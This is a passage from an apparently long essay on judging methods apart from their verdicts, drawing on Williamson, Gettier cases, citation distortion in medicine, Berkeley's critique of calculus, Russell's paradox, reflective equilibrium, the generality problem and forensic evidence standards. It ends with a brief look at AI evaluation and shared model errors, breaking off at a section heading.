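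Readers also debated the book in the comments on Leiter's *Williamson “the bullet-biter”*, a blog post about Greco's review. One argued that linguists can dismiss an occasional odd remark as a slip, but that a theory of a word's meaning should explain robust patterns in how people use it, though the reader was less sure that this holds in metaphysics. The objection is a good one for words like "if", because words get their meanings largely from how people use them. Williamson concedes that speakers' heuristics help determine what their words mean, and that a good interpretation makes those heuristics as reliable as it can, but adds that an inconsistent heuristic can't be right every time.

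Street's alternative to realism shares with this objection the idea that people's verdicts help to determine the truth, which would limit how wrong everyone can be. This may hold for the meaning of "heap", and for value if Street is right. It is much less plausible for other questions, for example whether insects can suffer, where everyone could agree and be mistaken.

Another commenter objected to the new book's reliance on "data", which can be false. In earlier work Williamson held that a person's evidence consists of what they know, so it can't include anything false. The commenter thought that the change brought back the psychological notion of evidence that Williamson had once criticised. But "data" is the more practical term for someone checking a method, because a philosopher who could already tell which verdicts were knowledge would have no need to check them.

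The argument over simplicity continued in a symposium on the book. Williamson criticizes a theory by Kit Fine that gives each sentence one set of states that would make it true and a separate set that would make it false. Williamson thinks the second set gives the theory too much freedom. Fine answered in *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*. According to Williamson's reply, in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Fine suggests that a theorist could use a fixed relation of exclusion between states, which would be a constant like the speed of light and not something to adjust. Williamson responds that people can still adjust a constant if they don't know its value, much as a physicist could explain awkward results by adding hidden dimensions to space. The exchange shows how hard it is to count the adjustable parts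 of a philosophical theory. Williamson's chapter describes the usual count, even in science, as a useful but imperfect heuristic.

If philosophers may blame any awkward verdict on a heuristic, they can protect a favourite theory from every counterexample. Williamson replies to Harvey Lederman, another critic in the symposium, that the heuristics for attributing beliefs are needed anyway to explain how people understand one another. In the first chapter, he asks that any proposed heuristic be simple, quick and useful in ordinary life, and leaves it to psychologists to test whether people really use it. The persistence heuristic would be a good one to test first. If Williamson's account is correct, people should become less willing to accept a step in a heap argument just after being reminded that a boundary is nearby, even if the step is no larger than before.

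## Wrong verdicts that spread and wrong methods that do little harm

The person who wrote 178 cm for a 173 cm shelf spoiled only one notebook entry, because nobody built anything from it. If a joiner had cut forty boards to that length, the same mistake would have spoiled them all. Conversely, a faulty method can do almost no damage. A tape with a misprint beyond the nine-metre mark gives correct figures in any house without a wall that long.

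### When one verdict can sink a theory

The philosophers Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call a method *error-fragile* if a single error is liable to have catastrophic effects. Williamson explains the idea with an imaginary community of scientists who discard a theory for good as soon as anyone reports an observation that conflicts with it. Observers sometimes make mistakes, so these scientists are in serious danger of permanently discarding any true theory they find.

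Real scientists rarely behave like this. They often treat a conflicting result as an anomaly and keep the theory until a rival can explain both the anomaly and the rest of the data. They also know that a prediction usually depends on other assumptions, such as how the apparatus works, and that one of those may be wrong. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi likewise argues that a counterexample in philosophy shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that people's intuitive judgments about imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth. Mathematicians can reject a conjecture because of one counterexample, but only after they have proved that it is one. Williamson thinks many philosophers come uncomfortably close to behaving like the imaginary scientists.

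Suppose philosophers test a theory of knowledge against sixty imaginary cases, and their verdict on each case has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. Every wrong verdict will contradict the true theory. They will reject the true theory 70% of the time if one counterexample is enough for rejection, but only 12% of the time if they require three. However, requiring three lets a false theory survive if it goes wrong in only one or two of the sixty cases. Requiring three also helps much less if the wrong verdicts share a source.

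Error-fragility is itself a fault of method. A mistaken verdict about an imaginary case would do little damage if philosophers treated it as one piece of evidence among sixty. It can lead them to reject a true theory only if they accept the rule that one counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Smith, Jones and ten coins

The best-known verdict of this kind concerns the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. *What Philosophers Know* (2009) traces the definition to Plato, who suggested it without clearly endorsing it, and notes that A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm later proposed similar ones. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a paper about three pages long. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who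 will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most philosophers say he doesn't know it.

More cases like this are easy to produce. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* describes how to start with a well-justified belief, add bad luck that would normally make it false, and then add good luck that makes it true anyway. Because cases built this way are so alike, a hundred of them provide little more evidence than one. If people are wrong about Smith, they are probably wrong about most of the others.

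Relying on this verdict, philosophers spent decades looking for a further condition to add to the definition, and each attempt provoked new counterexamples. Williamson compares this to astronomers adding circles upon circles to save the theory that the planets go round the Earth. David Lewis wrote in 1983 that nobody ever refutes a philosophical theory conclusively, "or hardly ever", and named Gödel and Gettier as possible exceptions.

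Some verdicts that philosophers have used in this way are unstable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, asked people about Truetemp, a man who doesn't know that a device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Keith Lehrer had used this case against reliabilism. People who had just read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature than people who read about Truetemp first. If philosophers accept or reject a theory because of one case, their decision could depend on which example they thought about beforehand.

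### The case for keeping the old definition

In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) argues that the verdict on Gettier's cases could be wrong. Utilitarianism sometimes implies that punishing an innocent person is right, and most philosophers count this against the theory without treating it as an immediate refutation. In the study of knowledge and causation, they usually reject a theory that conflicts with the verdict on a case. Weatherson thinks the practice in ethics is generally better because intuitions are so often wrong. Many people make systematic mistakes about logic and probability, and slavery seemed acceptable to many for thousands of years.

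Weatherson proposes four tests for a theory:

1. It should agree with most intuitions about cases, and a clash with a strong intuition counts for more than a clash with a weak one.
2. It should not have unacceptable general consequences.
3. It should pick out something of theoretical importance, and do so in terms that are theoretically important themselves.
4. It should be simple.

The old definition does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thinks it does better than its rivals on the other three. The third test explains why we no longer count whales as fish. People once grouped animals by whether they lived in water, and later realised that other similarities among fish mattered more. The difference between Smith and someone with ordinary knowledge might likewise turn out to matter less than it seems. Weatherson concludes only that the definition may be plausible enough to keep, though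 perhaps this is not likely.

Williamson thinks heuristics have misled philosophers about other cases, and he thinks Weatherson's idea is worth considering. But he thinks its defenders need to say which heuristic misleads people about Smith, find independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces this verdict. They also need to explain why "know" would refer to justified true belief when people don't use the word that way. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do any of these things.

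He also has objections to the definition that don't begin with Gettier's cases. People often explain what animals and small children do by saying what they know, but it seems out of place to ask whether a dog's belief is justified. In simple formal models, the definition also has an odd result. If A is true and a person justifiably believes B, the person counts as knowing "A or B", even if B is false and the person has no idea about A. (This second objection closely resembles Gettier's other counterexample, so it may be less independent than it looks.)

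If these objections work, philosophers would have had good reason to reject the definition even if they were wrong about Smith. Williamson goes further and conjectures that the search for analyses of words such as "know", "cause" and "free" never led anyone to discard a correct analysis, because there were none of that kind to find. On that view, philosophers may have wasted a lot of time, but they did not lose a true theory. The Gettier episode is therefore better evidence of how much can depend on one verdict than of how much damage a wrong verdict does.

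### An unsupported claim about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured how one claim spread through the medical literature. Many specialists had come to believe that beta-amyloid, a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures them. Greenberg collected the statements of this claim in English-language papers indexed by the medical database PubMed, and recorded which other papers they cited for it. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

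Only ten of the papers in the analysis reported experiments that tested the claim directly. Four supported it, all from the same laboratory. Six weakened or contradicted it, including two from that laboratory and three from independent laboratories. The independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 and no more than five in any of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Nobody published a rebuttal of the other six, and most authors didn't mention them.

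The claim spread largely through review articles, which contained no new experiments but were cited by later authors as support. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each paper cites the next. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. One review was on 63% of all the paths, and 95% of the paths included at least one of four reviews by a single research group.

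A few misreadings also spread a long way. One of the six critical papers reported no beta-amyloid in three of its five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations led to 7,848 supportive paths. Other citations presented a suggestion as fact. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications that relied on the claim, and found distortions of these kinds in eight.

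The number of paths exaggerates how many people the claim persuaded. If a review already has a thousand paths leading from it, one new paper that cites the review adds more than a thousand paths, though it represents only one more set of authors. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold while supportive paths grew 777-fold, and the growth in citations is probably a better guide to the growth of belief. Greenberg studied only why people believed the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true.

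Thousands of documents state that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops or takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced the two figures through 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures contained supporting data. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a document that gave no data or didn't contain the figure. Puy and colleagues then recalculated both shares from the available datasets and models. For wheat and maize, the share grown under irrigation came out between 18% and 50%, and was below 40% in four-fifths of their simulations. The share of water came out between 45% and 90%, and mostly between 70% and 85%. So the 40% figure is probably too high, while the 70% figure is plausible but perhaps a little low, even though it spread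 with little support.

Correcting the original verdict may not correct the papers that rely on it. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a false claim is established, researchers tend to cite papers that affirm it, which hinders efforts to criticise it. The claim about muscle fibres also couldn't have spread through four reviews if many authors didn't have the bad habit of citing reviews instead of experiments. As with error-fragility, one doubtful verdict spread widely because of a shared method.

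### Berkeley and the errors that cancel

A faulty method can still give right answers consistently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and mathematicians used it with great success although nobody could properly explain why it worked. George Berkeley, a philosopher and Anglican bishop, resented mathematicians who scoffed at religious mysteries while accepting infinitely small quantities. In his 1734 pamphlet *The Analyst*, he argued that they reached true conclusions through errors that cancelled each other.

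To find the slope of the curve y² = x at the point (1, 1), an early user of calculus would take an infinitely small step to the right, called dx, and call the resulting rise in the curve dy.

1. The new point is also on the curve, so (y + dy)² = x + dx.
2. Multiplying this out and subtracting y² = x leaves 2y·dy + dy² = dx.
3. Since dy is infinitely small, its square is negligible, so 2y·dy = dx.
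4. The slope is therefore dy/dx = 1/(2y), which is ½ at this point.

The answer is correct, but Berkeley found two errors in reasoning like this. The slope of a curve at a point is the slope of its tangent, the straight line that just touches it there. First, the method treats the curve as straight along the step, as if it rose by the same amount as the tangent. Second, it throws away dy² in step 3.

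Berkeley noticed that these errors cancel however large the step is, so a big step shows them clearly. Let dx be 3. The curve then goes from (1, 1) to (4, 2) and rises by 1, while the tangent rises by 1½. Using the curve's rise in place of the tangent's would give a slope of ⅓, which is too low. But dropping dy² gives a rise for the curve of 1½ instead of 1. The first error makes the rise ½ too small and the second makes it ½ too big, so the result is the correct slope, 1½ ÷ 3 = ½. For this curve, both errors always equal dy²/(2y).

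Berkeley accepted the conclusion. He wrote that error "may bring forth Truth, though it cannot bring forth Science". He complained that people who worked this way didn't know why their answers were right.

Berkeley's own explanation has weaknesses. To prove that the errors are equal, he relied on a theorem about tangents by the ancient Greek geometer Apollonius. The web page *George Berkeley*, which defends Leibniz, calls this circular because the theorem is equivalent to the result that calculus was supposed to deliver. That is a fair objection to the proof as an explanation of why calculus works, but the theorem is still useful for checking the answer because Apollonius reached it without calculus. Douglas Jesseph, who edited Berkeley's *De Motu and The Analyst* (1992), points out that Berkeley showed the errors cancelling only in particular examples and had no proof that they always do.

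Jesseph thinks much more highly of Berkeley's other objection, that mathematicians treated the same quantity first as something and then as nothing. Dividing by dx makes sense only if dx is not zero, but discarding the small term afterwards is exact only if that term is zero. Mathematicians eventually answered this with the theory of limits. If we drop nothing, step 2 gives dy/dx = 1/(2y + dy). This is ⅓ when the curve rises by 1, about 0.476 when it rises by 0.1, and about 0.498 when it rises by 0.01. The slope at the point is ½, the number these values approach. On this account there are no errors to cancel, and discarding the small term was an unexplained shortcut to the limit.

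Boman (2017), in *Ghosts of Departed Errors*, says that a coherent foundation for calculus took nearly two hundred years to develop. The delay did little harm for ordinary curves, because the shortcut and the limit give the same answer. The missing foundation mattered more in work on infinite sums. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who did much to make calculus rigorous, published a theorem about infinite sums of continuous functions. The theorem is false as mathematicians now usually read it, and Niels Abel soon pointed out exceptions.

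### An inconsistent theory of sets

Naive set theory had a worse fault than early calculus, because it contained a contradiction. In the late nineteenth century, the German logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic. One of his assumptions, Axiom V, implied that every condition determines a set of exactly the things that meet it. The condition "is a teaspoon", for example, determines the set of all teaspoons. Weatherson mentions Axiom V as something that seems true even to people who know it is false.

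Bertrand Russell discovered the contradiction in 1901 and wrote to Frege about it the following year:

1. Some sets are not members of themselves. The set of all teaspoons, for instance, is not a teaspoon.
2. By the axiom, there is a set R of all the sets that are not members of themselves.
3. If R is a member of itself, it doesn't meet the condition for being in R, so it is not a member of itself.
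4. If R is not a member of itself, it does meet the condition, so it is a member of itself.

In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If A is true, then "A or B" is true, whether or not B is true. If A is also false, B must be true. Naive set theory contains a contradiction, so it proves that 2 + 2 = 5, along with every other statement. A method can hardly have a more serious fault, yet nearly all of arithmetic, geometry and calculus survived.

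One reason is that mathematicians hardly ever used the faulty part. When they needed the set of even numbers, they picked it out of the whole numbers, a set they already had. Russell's contradiction comes from picking a set out of everything there is. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms that allow the first kind of selection but not the second, and with a few later additions they are enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. Even Frege had barely used the full strength of Axiom V. He needed it mainly to derive the principle that two collections have the same number of members exactly when their members can be paired off. Logicians later showed that the rest of his derivation of arithmetic relies only on this principle.

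Most results also had other support. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down an axiom about sets. Mathematicians were much surer of 2 + 2 = 4 than of Axiom V, so when the two conflicted, they kept the arithmetic and changed the axiom.

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is nothing more than logic, which required Axiom V to be a law of logic. Russell's letter arrived while the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was in press. Frege added an appendix that admitted the problem and proposed a repair, which also failed. The false axiom ruined his theory of what arithmetic is but did almost no damage to arithmetic itself.

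### Dependents and carry-through

These cases suggest that the expected damage from an error is the number of dependents multiplied by the chance that the error makes each one wrong. If the chance differs between dependents, we can add up the separate chances instead. As with reasoners A and B, the expected total is the same whether or not the dependents go wrong together.

| Source of error | Dependents | Chance of carry-through | Expected wrong dependents |
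|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty method | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| False lemma | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| False lemma, when most results have other support | 40 | 9% | 3.6 |

A lemma is a result that mathematicians prove mainly to use in other proofs. In the table, the false lemma is a single wrong verdict, but it does more than three times as much damage as the faulty method, even though the method has more than twice as many dependents. The third row assumes that each result also has a second, separate argument, which fails one time in ten. A result is then wrong only if the lemma's error would carry through and the second argument also fails, which reduces the damage by nine-tenths. This is roughly how Euclid's proof protected the primes from Axiom V. A second review that cites the same four papers would not give this protection.

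The table assumes that the method and the lemma are wrong. Someone deciding which to check first would also need to consider how likely each is to be wrong. If forty mathematicians have used the lemma and it has a 1% chance of being false, its expected damage is 0.36 results. If the method has a 20% chance of being faulty, its expected damage is 2 results, so the method should come first after all.

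The chance that an error carries through each link matters even more in long chains. Suppose a verdict supports three others, each of those supports three more, and so on for ten steps. The first verdict then has 88,572 dependents. A mistake in it will spoil only about six of them on average if an error has a 30% chance of passing along each link, but about 800 if the chance is 60%. People who check a claim before building on it can therefore contain an error even in a huge network, while those who repeat a claim from a review let nearly every error through.

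Methods usually have more dependents than verdicts because every use of a method adds one. A verdict gains a dependent only when somebody builds on it, and nobody builds on most of the figures in a householder's notebook. The exceptions tend to be verdicts that many people can use, such as a lemma, a memorable counterexample or a statistic suited to a paper's introduction. Some of these eventually become part of a method. Gettier's verdict that Smith had a justified true belief but not knowledge became a test that every new theory of knowledge had to pass. If a verdict used this way is wrong, the error affects every use of the test. A flawed metric can have the same effect in AI research.

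People can often count dependents without knowing whether anything is wrong. In Greenberg's network, four reviews carried 95% of the citation paths, and a reader could discover this without knowing any biology. Estimating the chance that an error carries through to a dependent is harder, because someone has to ask whether the dependent would still stand if the verdict or method behind it were false. This is easy to answer for Euclid's theorem about primes, but for a grant application that describes beta-amyloid as an early cause of muscle damage, the reader would have to find the original experiments.

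## Whether a method can be judged apart from its verdicts

Auditing a method separately makes sense only if someone can tell whether the method is good without already knowing which of its verdicts are right. Sceptics have doubted since antiquity that anyone can do this.

### The problem of the criterion

People need a sound method to tell true verdicts from false ones, but to find out whether a method is sound, they need to know whether its verdicts are true. Philosophers call this circle the *problem of the criterion*, or "the wheel". Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who wrote around 200 AD, set it out when discussing the Stoics, who believed that some impressions carry a mark of their own truth. Michel de Montaigne revived it in the sixteenth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, philosophers discuss it today mainly because of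 Roderick Chisholm.

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, borrows a comparison from Descartes. Anyone can sort good apples from bad, because they already know how each kind looks, feels and tastes. Someone who wants to sort their beliefs has no such test to start with, and if they adopt one, they have to ask how they know it is a good test. Chisholm describes three responses. A sceptic concludes that nobody can begin sorting. A *methodist* starts with a method and uses it to sort the verdicts, while a *particularist* starts with some verdicts and uses them to sort the methods.

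Chisholm's main example of a methodist is David Hume, who held that beliefs about the world must be based on sensations. Chisholm objects that this rule is extremely broad and that its defenders gave no reason for choosing it over another. The rule also rejects good beliefs, because applied strictly it implies that people can know they are having certain sensations but not that trees or houses exist. Chisholm sides with particularists such as G. E. Moore, who would hold up a hand and say that any theory implying nobody can know it is a hand must be wrong. Thomas Reid made the same point with the example of a traveller on the wrong road, who may suspect nothing while the road is good but needs no great judgement to see the mistake when it ends in a coal pit.

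If methodism is right, an auditor can examine a method without looking at its verdicts, by comparing it with an accepted standard. But someone also has to check the standard. Reid checked Hume's by looking at a sample of its verdicts, those about ordinary things.

If particularism is right, an auditor needs some verdicts first but can then generalise from them to judge other methods. After seeing many arguments fail, people learn that a method which contradicts itself is faulty, and they can apply that lesson to a method whose verdicts nobody can check.

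Chisholm admits that particularism begs the question against its rivals, but adds that they do too. His only positive argument is that we do know many things, which particularists assume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Amico's complaint that this gives no independent reason to prefer particularism.

One of Chisholm's own criteria should worry an auditor more. Following Augustine, he says people should trust their senses and memory unless something about the particular occasion, such as having been drugged, gives them reason not to. This works well for catching verdict errors. But a method error is present on every occasion, so no single occasion may stand out as suspicious. For example, someone who has always misread a 3 as an 8 will find nothing odd about today's reading.

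### Adjusting rules and verdicts together

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman proposed starting with rules and verdicts at the same time. We change a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the same idea to justice in 1971 and called it *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

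Rawls begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He treats these judgments, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, as provisional fixed points that a person may give up. In a narrow reflective equilibrium, someone finds principles that fit their existing judgments with only small changes. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

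On this view, a method can't be judged apart from its verdicts. When a rule conflicts with a verdict, an auditor knows that one of them must go, but not which. Mathematicians gave up Frege's Axiom V because they were surer of arithmetic than of the axiom. Weatherson would consider keeping the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and giving up the verdict that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

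Agreement between rules and verdicts also doesn't show that the rules are right, since an inaccurate tape measure agrees with every measurement taken with it. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method further, therefore added an independence constraint, which requires the wider theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly separate from the judgments the principle was built to fit.

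The encyclopedia gives an example of how someone could break the constraint. A person is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. They support the principle with the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice and that nobody ever makes a free choice. Together these theories imply the principle, but if the person denies free choice only because of the original conviction, they add no support. An auditor could discover this without knowing whether the principle is true, by tracing where each reason comes from, as Greenberg did with citations about muscle disease.

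Reflective equilibrium can also be used on itself, and philosophers disagree about whether a method gains any support from passing its own test. This looks like Roxanne's bootstrapping with the fuel gauge. Her gauge was bound to pass, but reflective equilibrium has the advantage that it could fail, because someone who reflects on their methods might conclude that reflection is a poor guide.

### One verdict, three methods

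Before examining a method, an auditor has to decide which method produced the verdict. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, explain why this is hard. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple nearby. She formed this belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also formed it by recognising a leaf shape, which is more reliable, and by identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), which is usually unreliable. All three descriptions are true, so reliabilists have to say which one decides whether her belief is justified.

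The short tape raises the same problem. Suppose the householder records a two-metre wall as 204 cm, and one tape in forty from the factory has the misprint. A verdict counts as right if it is within half a centimetre of the true length, and we ignore every other source of error.

| Description of the method | Share of verdicts right | What the wrong figure seems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring this wall with this tape at noon on Tuesday | 0 out of 1 | A single mistake |
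| Measuring with this tape | None, for anything longer than about 25 cm | One of many errors with the same cause |
| Measuring with a new tape from this factory | 97.5% | Bad luck with a good method |

If a method is described narrowly enough, any error in it counts as a verdict error. When the description includes the wall, the day and the hour, the householder has used the "method" only once, so its fault can't affect any other verdict. Describing the method broadly, as measuring with the factory's tapes, also hides the fault, because those tapes are nearly always right.

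Narrow descriptions are especially misleading in philosophy and mathematics, where many claims, if true, couldn't have been false. Conee and Feldman point out that a process defined so narrowly that it can lead to only one such claim is either always right or always wrong. Under that description, a lucky guess at a theorem would count as the result of an infallible method.

They also imagine Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, then his method is perfectly reliable when described as calling any tree with such leaves an elm. But that description leaves out the numerology, which would fail badly on other trees.

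For an auditor, the best reply is to choose the description that predicts which other verdicts will fail. "Measuring with this tape" predicts that the shelf and window measurements in the notebook are wrong too. The narrow description predicts nothing about them, and the broad one wrongly suggests that they are probably fine.

James Beebe proposed something similar for reliabilists. He takes the relevant method to be the broadest class of cases that can't be split in a way that changes the chance of a true belief. "Measuring with the factory's tapes" is too broad, because separating good tapes from misprinted ones changes that chance a great deal. The day of the week makes no difference, so "measuring with this tape on Tuesdays" is too narrow.

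Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson found a flaw in this proposal. Kampa illustrates it in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* with a process that has produced three true beliefs and two false ones. Someone can always split the process into the uses that gave true beliefs and the uses that gave false ones. The first "method" is then always right and the second always wrong, so calling a method reliable only means that its verdict was true. To prevent this, Kampa allows a split only if the two parts differ in the problem they solve, the procedure they use or the kind of system that carries it out.

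A simpler rule for an auditor is that the description must apply before anyone knows which verdicts are wrong. "The uses of this tape that gave wrong answers" fails this rule because nobody could use it to decide which walls to measure again. Some descriptions satisfy the rule without identifying the cause. If the factory misprinted its tapes only in March, "tapes sold in April" might predict the errors well, but changing the sale date wouldn't fix the tapes.

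Conee and Feldman would probably not accept this as a solution. When Ernest Sosa suggested that the relevant types are those a community can usefully generalise about, they replied that several types may be useful in this way. That is a serious problem for a theory in which a belief's justification must depend on a single type. It matters less to an auditor, who can use "this tape" to decide which figures to redo and "tapes printed in March" to decide which other households to warn.

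Auditors should still be careful about the first description that comes to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports experiments by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had arrived at them. People tended to choose the same verbs. Olsson hopes that such agreement will solve the problem for reliabilists. But asked how the householder got 204 cm, most people would probably answer "by measuring", which is too broad to reveal the misprint.

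### Expert evidence in American courts

American judges often have to decide whether a jury may hear a scientific expert, though they usually can't judge the science themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two boys with birth defects blamed a morning sickness drug that the boys' mothers had taken. The Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether an expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether there are standards for using it and how widely scientists accept it. The Court said the focus must be "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate".

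The Court qualified this four years later in *General Electric v. Joiner*. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, argued that exposure to chemicals called PCBs had contributed to his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with very large doses. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It said that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may find too great a gap between the data and the expert's opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed on this point, arguing that the difference between method and conclusion is as categorical as the difference between means and ends.

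The disagreement looks a lot like the generality problem. Joiner's experts said that they had weighed all the available evidence, which is how regulators assess chemicals. Their method was respectable under that description, but very weak when described as inferring the cause of one man's cancer from experiments on injected infant mice. A judge who chooses between these descriptions largely decides whether the jury will hear the experts. The most useful description is probably between the two, namely that the experts applied results from huge doses in one species to much smaller exposures in another. Scientists can investigate how often inferences of that kind are correct without knowing what caused Joiner's cancer.

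Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, has moved in the same direction as *Joiner*. Since 2000 it has required enough data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Many judges left it to the jury to decide whether the data were sufficient and the methods reliably applied. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 makes clear that the side offering the expert must show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. It also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method. An expert who uses a sound method but claims more than it can support, as FBI examiners did with hair evidence, should fail this test.

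In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made a similar distinction for forensic science. A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown that it gives consistent, accurate results with a known error rate low enough for its intended use. It has *validity as applied* in a particular case if the examiner can use it reliably, did so, and doesn't overstate what the result means. The council found that bite-mark comparison lacked foundational validity. Annie Dookhan's laboratory had sound drug tests, but she faked results, so the failure was in how the tests were applied.

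The council still used verdicts to judge some methods. For methods that rely on an examiner's judgement, it insisted on studies in which examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. It accepted fingerprint comparison because of such studies, but warned that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. The Justice Department objected in 2021 that the council was wrong to treat these studies as the only acceptable proof. But where such studies are possible, they offer a practical way to avoid checking a method only against verdicts that depend on it. A court can judge a method without knowing whether the defendant left the fingerprint, because researchers have already tested the method on other fingerprints whose source they knew independently.

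### Standards that define success

For some questions, there are no cases with known answers to test a method on, as there are with fingerprints whose source is known. Some people who work on AI safety use the term *wisdom concepts* for ideas that help define a catastrophic mistake but that nobody can clearly verify. These include what makes a belief rational when there is little evidence, what makes a decision rational, and what counts as progress in philosophy.

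One worry is that an AI could have an excellent record on every question with a checkable answer and still have bad standards for questions without one. Suppose such a system defends its principles of reasoning by saying that they work, since its forecasts have been accurate and its plans have succeeded. A critic can reply that this record covers only the checkable questions. To extend it to the others, the system needs a further principle about when past success is a guide to unfamiliar cases, and the record alone can't establish that principle. The critic can also say that principles of this kind help define "working", so an appeal to success assumes them.

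The second reply is easier to see in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational choice. You can take either only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing £1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put £1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, or left it empty if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box receive £900,000 on average, and people who take both receive £101,000.

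Some philosophers think these figures prove that taking one box is rational. Others accept the figures but say that the money was already in place, so taking both boxes would have left every person £1,000 richer than taking one. Running the game another million times wouldn't settle the matter, because the two sides agree about the results but disagree about which comparison measures success. In ordinary life their rules nearly always lead to the same choice, so a record of success in business or engineering wouldn't be evidence for one rule over the other.

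This matters for AI because people may hand such questions to AI systems, whose initial standards could then influence how later systems approach the same questions. Developers could ask an AI to follow the views the developers themselves would hold after ideal reflection, but someone would still have to say what makes reflection ideal.

### Verdicts that are secure enough

A particularist can reply that people can test a method against a few secure verdicts without knowing the correct answer to every question. Examples include Moore's claim that he has a hand and the claim that a single grain of sand is not a heap.

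These verdicts needn't be certain. In the earlier example of a reasoner whose method might be faulty, finding one wrong verdict with an independent key raised the chance of a fault from 10% to 53%. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the checker is only 99% sure of it, a disagreement raises the chance to 48%. If the checker is 80% sure, it rises only to 19%, because the checker may well be the one who is wrong.

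The calculation assumes that the checker's confidence is well founded and doesn't come from the method under test, but either assumption can be false. Many people once felt sure that slavery was acceptable, and a checker who relied on that verdict would have marked down a better moral method for disagreeing. A critic can also ask by what standard anyone is 99% sure about Moore's hand. Particularists can't answer that without begging the question, but the same doubt applies to fingerprints and tape measures, so it isn't a special problem for unverifiable questions.

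The reply works better for rejecting standards than for choosing between those that remain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, and is willing to bet accordingly. They will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so they will lose 20p whatever happens. Nearly everyone would agree, without knowing whether it will rain, that something is wrong with this person's method.

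Two people can both pass this test even if one gives rain a 10% chance and dryness 90%, while the other gives the reverse. Comparing their forecasts with the weather over a few weeks will show who is the better forecaster. If they disagree in the same way about whether insects can suffer, both still pass, but nobody yet knows of an observation that would show whose judgment is better.

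## Shared errors in AI reasoners

Developers often use one AI model to mark another's answers, or take a majority vote among several. Both practices rely on the models making different mistakes. If they make the same ones, wrong answers will pass the marking and win the vote. Several teams have measured how often language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the same mistakes.

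### How often models are wrong together

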